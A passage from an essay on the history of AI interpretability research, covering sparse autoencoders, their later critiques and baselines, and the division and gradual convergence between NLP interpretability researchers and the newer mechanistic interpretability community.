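plus a small penalty on *D*. This is nearly the same loss as above, except that they had to search for each word's *a* separately, where an autoencoder computes it in one step. Arora and colleagues used about 2,000 dictionary entries and allowed each word at most five.

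In 2018, Anant Subramanian and colleagues published SPINE, which applied a sparse autoencoder to word vectors. They tested it by showing people the top words for one dimension along with an intruder, a word that didn't belong. People picked out the intruder about 70 per cent of the time with SPINE's vectors and about 25 per cent of the time with the original ones. SPINE is perhaps the closest NLP precedent for the sparse autoencoders used on transformers, although its word vectors don't depend on context and aren't an intermediate step in a model's computation.

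In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues extended sparse coding to transformers by learning a single sparse dictionary for BERT's hidden states across its layers. They found entries for word meanings, sentence patterns and longer-range structure. Olshausen was a coauthor, so the link between the neuroscience and transformer research includes a shared author as well as citations.

Work by two groups made the method popular in 2023. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to a one-layer transformer. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues cited Yun's paper as one of their few precedents, but named as their motivation a report that Lee Sharkey and colleagues had posted on the AI Alignment Forum in December 2022. That report responded to superposition as the circuits programme described it. The NLP work was therefore cited, but it doesn't seem to have prompted the research.

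The motivation from neurons with several meanings didn't come only from vision research either. Besides Olah's work, Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the interpretability illusion in BERT and a 2020 study by Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas. But the illusion was a warning about interpreting neurons, while Olah and colleagues hypothesized about what the neurons were mixing.

### Probes and random networks again

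Sparse autoencoders became much larger, and in 2024 Anthropic trained one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Reconstructing a hidden state is useful only as a step toward other goals, and in 2025 several groups compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features with classifiers trained on ordinary hidden states, using 113 yes-or-no datasets. The comparison covered conditions in which good features should help, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Classifiers using the features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to the available methods gave no consistent improvement. Neel Nanda co-wrote the paper, so this criticism came from within the newer community.

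*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tested how well various methods detect and steer towards 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. For detection, the difference between average hidden states had a mean AUROC of about 0.94, and sparse autoencoders about 0.70. The comparison was somewhat unfair, since the first method learned from labelled examples, while the researchers picked each autoencoder feature by its automatically generated description. When they used labels to pick the feature, the autoencoders' score rose to about 0.92, so the autoencoders often contained a suitable feature, but the descriptions were a poor guide to it. For steering, on a scale from 0 to 2, autoencoders scored about 0.17, differences of averages 0.24, and asking for the concept in the prompt 0.89.

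These tests repeat Köhn's comparison of linear probes with clustered word vectors, since clustering, like an autoencoder, finds structure without labels. The results don't rule out using sparse autoencoders to find concepts that nobody thought to label, which is what researchers most want them for.

Thomas Heap and colleagues repeated a different control in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then scored the features with an automatic test, in which one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict when it is active. The scores were similar for the trained and random models. As with Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM, enough of the input probably survives the random weights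 for a feature to respond reliably to a particular word. Features in the trained models tended to be more abstract, but the automatic scores didn't capture this difference. Mueller and colleagues think that sparse autoencoder features are typically easier to interpret than neurons, but doubt that anyone can yet measure this reliably.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Anton Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead, for example by fixing its feature directions at random values.

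| Test | Trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 9 per cent of the features, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

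The MLP is another baseline. Its output is a weighted sum of value vectors, much as an autoencoder's output is a weighted sum of dictionary entries, and it typically has four times as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on Geva and colleagues' reading of these vectors and reports the result in its title. If this result holds generally, the model's own weights already provided part of what researchers had hoped to gain by training a separate dictionary.

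### The four ancestries compared

The last column of the table rates the evidence for descent, which can be strong for one source and weak for another.

| Method | NLP source | Vision source | Other source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None for the forum post; Kao and colleagues and Geva and colleagues had similar methods | None documented | nostalgebraist's own experiments with GPT-2 | Fairly strong for independent invention, from the post itself and missing citations |
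| Steering vectors | Word analogies; Subramani and colleagues | Directions in image generators, partly inspired by word analogies | None documented | Strong for both, since Turner and colleagues cite them; weak for concept activation vectors |
| Rank-one model editing | Earlier fact editors; Geva and colleagues' account of MLPs | Bau's editing of image generators | Associative memories from 1972 | Strong for the mathematics from vision, with a shared author; strong for the problem from NLP |
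| Sparse autoencoders | Sparse word vectors; Yun's dictionary for BERT | Superposition and neurons with several meanings | Sparse coding in neuroscience | Strong for neuroscience and vision; moderate for NLP, which later papers cite but do not name as their motivation |

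## Did the newcomers ignore or reinvent the NLP work?

The newcomers reinvented some NLP methods and overlooked others, but many of their main papers acknowledged NLP work, and some of what they wanted to explain was new. Saphra and Wiegreffe blame a split between two communities more than any difference in methods. Both had worked on NLP interpretability for years, so their account comes from the NLP side, though it is fairly generous to the newcomers.

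### A name chosen for image networks

When Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability", most researchers who wanted to interpret image classifiers used saliency maps. In the simplest version, each pixel gets the value

saliency = |∂(class score) / ∂(pixel)|

If raising one pixel by 0.01 raises the score for "dog" by 0.05, that pixel has a saliency of 5. If the same change to another pixel raises the score by 0.001, its saliency is 0.1. A saliency map shows which pixels the score is sensitive to, but not how the network gets from pixels to "dog". In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that some widely used methods still produced much the same map, so those maps were poor evidence even of sensitivity.

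Many of Olah's colleagues at Google Brain had lost faith in saliency maps. He later recalled that, shortly before he left, a senior colleague had dismissed all interpretability as "bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such sceptics to look again. At OpenAI he used the name for the goal of understanding how a network's weights implement algorithms, and he and his colleagues first used it publicly in the Distill series.

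That goal was new and important in computer vision, but NLP researchers had only occasionally borrowed saliency maps. They mostly worked with the geometry of hidden states, attention maps, probes and neurons, all of which the newer community now uses, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out. NLP researchers were already looking inside their models when Olah and his colleagues turned to language in 2021, so the name no longer set the newcomers apart from most of the field. The contrast with saliency maps has also faded, since attribution patching relies on gradients too.

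### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

People now use "mechanistic interpretability" in four senses, which Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish as follows:

- *narrow technical*: research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model, meaning how some of its internal states produce others and eventually the output
- *broad technical*: any research that describes a model's internals
- *narrow cultural*: research by the newer community
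- *broad cultural*: all research on interpreting AI, especially language models

The table applies these definitions to five pieces of work.

| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linzen and colleagues' test of verb agreement | No | No | No | Yes |
| Belinkov and colleagues' probes of translation systems | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vig and colleagues' interventions on GPT-2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
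| Labelling a sparse autoencoder's features by the text that activates them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The account of induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Vig and colleagues' study meets the strictest of these definitions of "mechanistic" because it found components that carry a causal effect, but it falls outside the narrow cultural sense. That sense does cover labelled features, even though features can be labelled without testing their causal role.

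Who did mechanistic interpretability first depends on how the term is defined. If it covers every study of a model's internals, Shi, Padhi and Knight were doing it in 2016, four years before the term appeared. If it requires an intervention, Giulianelli and colleagues have a good claim to have been first, in 2018. If it requires reading an algorithm from a network's weights, NLP precedents are much rarer, though Lakretz and colleagues came close with their 2019 study of an LSTM.

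Nanda's glossary gives a definition of the last kind, reverse engineering a network from its learned weights into algorithms people can understand. But Saphra and Wiegreffe note that when he compares the field with the rest of interpretability, he says it "feels distinct" and refers to its culture and research taste. He counts activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, the editing work that used activation patching. Jacob Andreas suspected in 2024 that the distinction was mainly one of "the authors' social network".

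### The complaints

Most of the complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected are short social media posts from 2023. Belinkov welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling language models through their internal representations, and called it important. But he objected that it did not engage with about five years of work on the same topics, including direct precedents and better baselines. Yoav Artzi wrote that another result reminded him of an example in a 2014 paper on word vectors by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, though he acknowledged that current models probably did much better.

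Shauli Ravfogel, who had developed INLP for removing properties from hidden states, made a more specific complaint about a post that used autoencoders. He wrote that others had already published many of its claims, apart from the autoencoder itself, and he strongly suspected that many of the findings didn't need one. The 2025 comparisons later partly supported him, because simple differences between average hidden states detected and steered concepts at least as well as sparse autoencoders.

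Researchers also complained about neglect of fields other than NLP. In 2024 Tim Davidson found it both exciting and worrying to watch people rediscover that representations can lie on curved surfaces with unusual shapes. An anonymous commentator thought Anthropic should have drawn on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from a few measurements, which bears directly on superposition. So the newcomers probably overlooked work in several fields, including NLP.

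Posts like these are evidence that established researchers were irritated, but not of how often the newcomers overlooked earlier work. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made the same complaint at greater length in early 2023, in a blog series called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He discussed the series on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research. Casper considered himself part of the AI safety community he was criticising, so we can't attribute his complaint to rivalry between fields.

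Casper had often heard people in that community advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. He thought this led them to rename and repeat existing work. One of his examples was superposition. Since at least 2012, machine learning researchers had studied "entangled" representations, in which single neurons mix several factors, and how to separate those factors. Casper concluded that two groups were working on the same problem under different names. That seems a little too strong, because superposition adds a reason for the mixing, which is that a layer has more features than dimensions. But anyone who searched only for "superposition" would have missed most of the earlier attempts to separate mixed features. Casper acknowledged that the circuits researchers discussed related work much more thoroughly in 2022 than they had in 2020.

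Another example was contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022 for finding out whether a language model represents a statement as true. Collin Burns and colleagues took each yes-or-no question and wrote one version with the answer "yes" and one with "no". They then trained a probe on the model's hidden states without telling it which answers were correct. If *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions, training minimises

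*L* = (*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

averaged over questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second penalises hedging. A probe that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while one that answers 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01.

Casper objected that Burns and colleagues called their method a probe but did not engage with the probing literature, where others had already trained probes without labels. But the case doesn't cleanly separate newcomers from NLP researchers, because one of the paper's four authors was Dan Klein, a well-known NLP researcher.

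### The replies

One reply is that the newcomers had a different aim. Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves describe that aim in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) as specifying a network's computation completely. Few NLP researchers had tried to do this, since they typically wanted to know whether a model had learned some piece of grammar, and where in the model. But Bereska and Gavves also contrast the new approach with black-box methods, which they say interpretability had mostly relied on. That contrast is fair for saliency maps, but not for NLP research, where people had spent years training probes on hidden states and deleting neurons.

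Another reply is that the newcomers held explanations to a higher standard. Nanda (2024), in the conference talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, said that the task was to reach a rigorous understanding "without tricking ourselves". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), writing from outside both communities in *Unboxing the Black Box*, report that the newcomers defended their work as giving deeper insight through detailed mechanisms. This is a good defence of the work on induction heads and the indirect-object circuit, which explained how one head used another's output, as earlier studies of single heads had not. It is a weak defence of a new probe or steering vector, because those methods explain no more of the computation than their NLP predecessors did.

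The charge of ignoring NLP is also wrong for some of the best-known papers. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged earlier work on attention heads in 2021, and the papers on ROME and the indirect-object circuit both credited Vig's mediation analysis. Tutorials and summaries left out many of these credits, so later readers could easily believe the field began in 2021.

Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people who had not yet begun a doctorate which area most excited them, they overwhelmingly chose mechanistic interpretability. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have given millions of dollars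 in grants. This popularity and funding explain why many NLP researchers wanted to join the newcomers as well as criticise them, though they don't resolve the complaint about citations.

### Separate places to publish

Much of the mutual ignorance came from the two groups having separate institutions. NLP researchers had the BlackboxNLP workshop, held every year since 2018 (BlackboxNLP, 2026), and an interpretability track at the main ACL conference from 2020. The newcomers wrote for LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss the risks of AI, and met at events such as an invitation-only workshop at MIT in 2023. Many came from outside machine learning through MATS, a training programme in AI safety research. Some people in the alignment community opposed publishing interpretability work at all, because they feared it would help others build dangerous systems.

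Much of the exchange was therefore invisible to academics. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), for example, summarises discussions among researchers at Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind, and some independent researchers. The summary was public, but readers had to know where to look. Even for 2024, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 23 publications when they searched the academic database Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning". They explain that the databases don't list the blogs and forums, and that some relevant papers don't use the term.

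NLP conferences also gave people who were used to sharing results online immediately good reason to publish elsewhere. Until 2024, ACL's rules restricted when authors could post and publicise papers under their own names during review. Michael Saxon complained in 2023 that many people who studied large language models didn't engage with ACL papers, but he partly blamed this policy, which he thought was driving young researchers away.

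Interpretability research within NLP was meanwhile growing quickly. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted 90 interpretability and analysis papers at ACL and its sister conference EMNLP in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that had existed since 2020. In a citation graph of 185,384 papers, they found that most citations to interpretability papers came from work on other topics. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61 per cent of whom did not work on interpretability. Nearly all of them (133) thought the research important, and most agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly without it, though few thought progress would have been impossible.

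These results measure influence on NLP, not on the circuits programme. Mosbach and colleagues started from ACL and EMNLP papers, and they warn that their analysis may miss influential work from machine learning conferences, forums and Anthropic's blog. Their survey also probably attracted people who already liked interpretability. Still, some ideas from the circuits programme had reached NLP by 2024. Some respondents named forum or blog posts, and Mosbach and colleagues list Elhage's "residual stream" beside Geva's key-value memories as examples of new metaphors for understanding models.

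### From shared panels to shared benchmarks

In 2023 Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, publicly invited the newcomers to submit their work to NLP conferences. He argued that meeting there would help even if they disagreed with other approaches. That year's BlackboxNLP included a panel on mechanistic interpretability with researchers from the newer community. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Nanda conceded there that the newcomers had begun to publish at general machine learning conferences but had not made the same effort with specialised NLP venues.

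Since then the two groups have met more often at the newcomers' venues. Nanda and Mor Geva helped organise ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* in 2024, and David Bau gave the first talk. The speakers at NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2024) on interventions in models were Nanda, Atticus Geiger, Fernanda Viégas (who had worked on the BERT illusion) and Jacob Steinhardt (who had worked on the indirect-object circuit). But in slides from late 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe said that the newcomers still rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, "despite outreach".

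BlackboxNLP adapted anyway, and its *Call for Papers* (2025) lists mechanistic interpretability among its topics alongside probing. That year it also ran a competition on MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods (BlackboxNLP, 2025). In one track, teams looked for the parts of a model that form a circuit. In the other, they looked for where a model stores a variable of a proposed algorithm, the problem that Geiger and colleagues had studied with interchange interventions. To enter the final ranking, every team had to test its method on the indirect-object task, which came from the newer community.

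Newcomers have also taken up older NLP methods. In his interview with Wiblin for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had "become a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. He wants to use them as one of several safety measures. Köhn and Belinkov used much the same tool for a different purpose.

Reviews now have authors from both groups. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, as well as Bau, Geva, Geiger and Casper. Barez's co-authors on a 2026 survey include Saphra, Geva, Yanai Elazar (who led the work on amnesic probing) and Hassan Sajjad (who helped probe translation systems in 2017). The survey has sections on control tasks, probe complexity and amnesic probing. It also compares the search for circuits with research from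 the 1990s, before either community existed, that extracted simple state machines from recurrent networks.

The two groups also share weaknesses. The BlackboxNLP (2026) reproducibility challenge invited researchers to retest published findings against stronger baselines, including random ones. Its organisers warned that probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analysis can all yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They cited NLP papers and LessWrong posts in a single list to support the challenge.

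Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect, however, that the shared label "mechanistic" hides a continuing split, and that NLP researchers adopted it partly because students and funders were looking for it. Shared benchmarks and authors are better evidence of convergence than a shared label, since people can adopt a label without reading each other's work.

### What did the separation cost?

The most obvious possible harm from the division between the newcomers and NLP researchers is duplicated work, but it is hard to measure. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the division leads to duplicated effort and give many examples of similar methods, but they don't estimate how much time researchers lost. Similar papers are not necessarily a waste, because a second group may confirm a result, extend it to larger models or explain it better.

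Contrast-consistent search is a more persuasive case, because the neglected literature contained a relevant warning. NLP researchers had known since 2015 that a probe may succeed by using something other than the property its designers have in mind. In December 2023, a year after the method appeared, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that arbitrary features could satisfy its training loss as well as truth could. Suppose a hidden state records some irrelevant detail that is always present in one version of a question and absent from the other. A probe that reads this detail can give probabilities of 1 and 0 every time, for a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues guarded against the most obvious such detail, the words "yes" and "no". Someone who had paid closer attention to the probing literature might have tested for others sooner.

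It is also unclear how much of this neglect the split caused, because NLP researchers overlook each other's work too. Geva and colleagues did not cite Kao's version of the logit lens, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that many recent papers cite INLP but not its better successors. ACL's *The Big Picture 2026* (2026) is a call for papers for an NLP workshop on how research builds on earlier work. Its organisers include Elazar and Allyson Ettinger, who both contributed to early probing research.

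Researchers generally favour work from their own field. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found that NLP, machine learning and vision papers from 2015 to 2024 cited their own field 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would have if authors had chosen papers at random. NLP and vision were the most isolated from each other. These figures cover whole fields, not just interpretability, but they suggest that people arriving from vision would have known little NLP research even without forums and private workshops.

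Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of the split, which would require comparing how long methods took to spread within each community with how long they took to cross between them. The comparison would also have to account for possible benefits of working apart. For example, Elhage and colleagues knew about probing but chose to start from the weights of very small models instead. If they had begun by asking what information each layer contained, as most NLP researchers did, they might have taken longer to work out how two attention heads work together.
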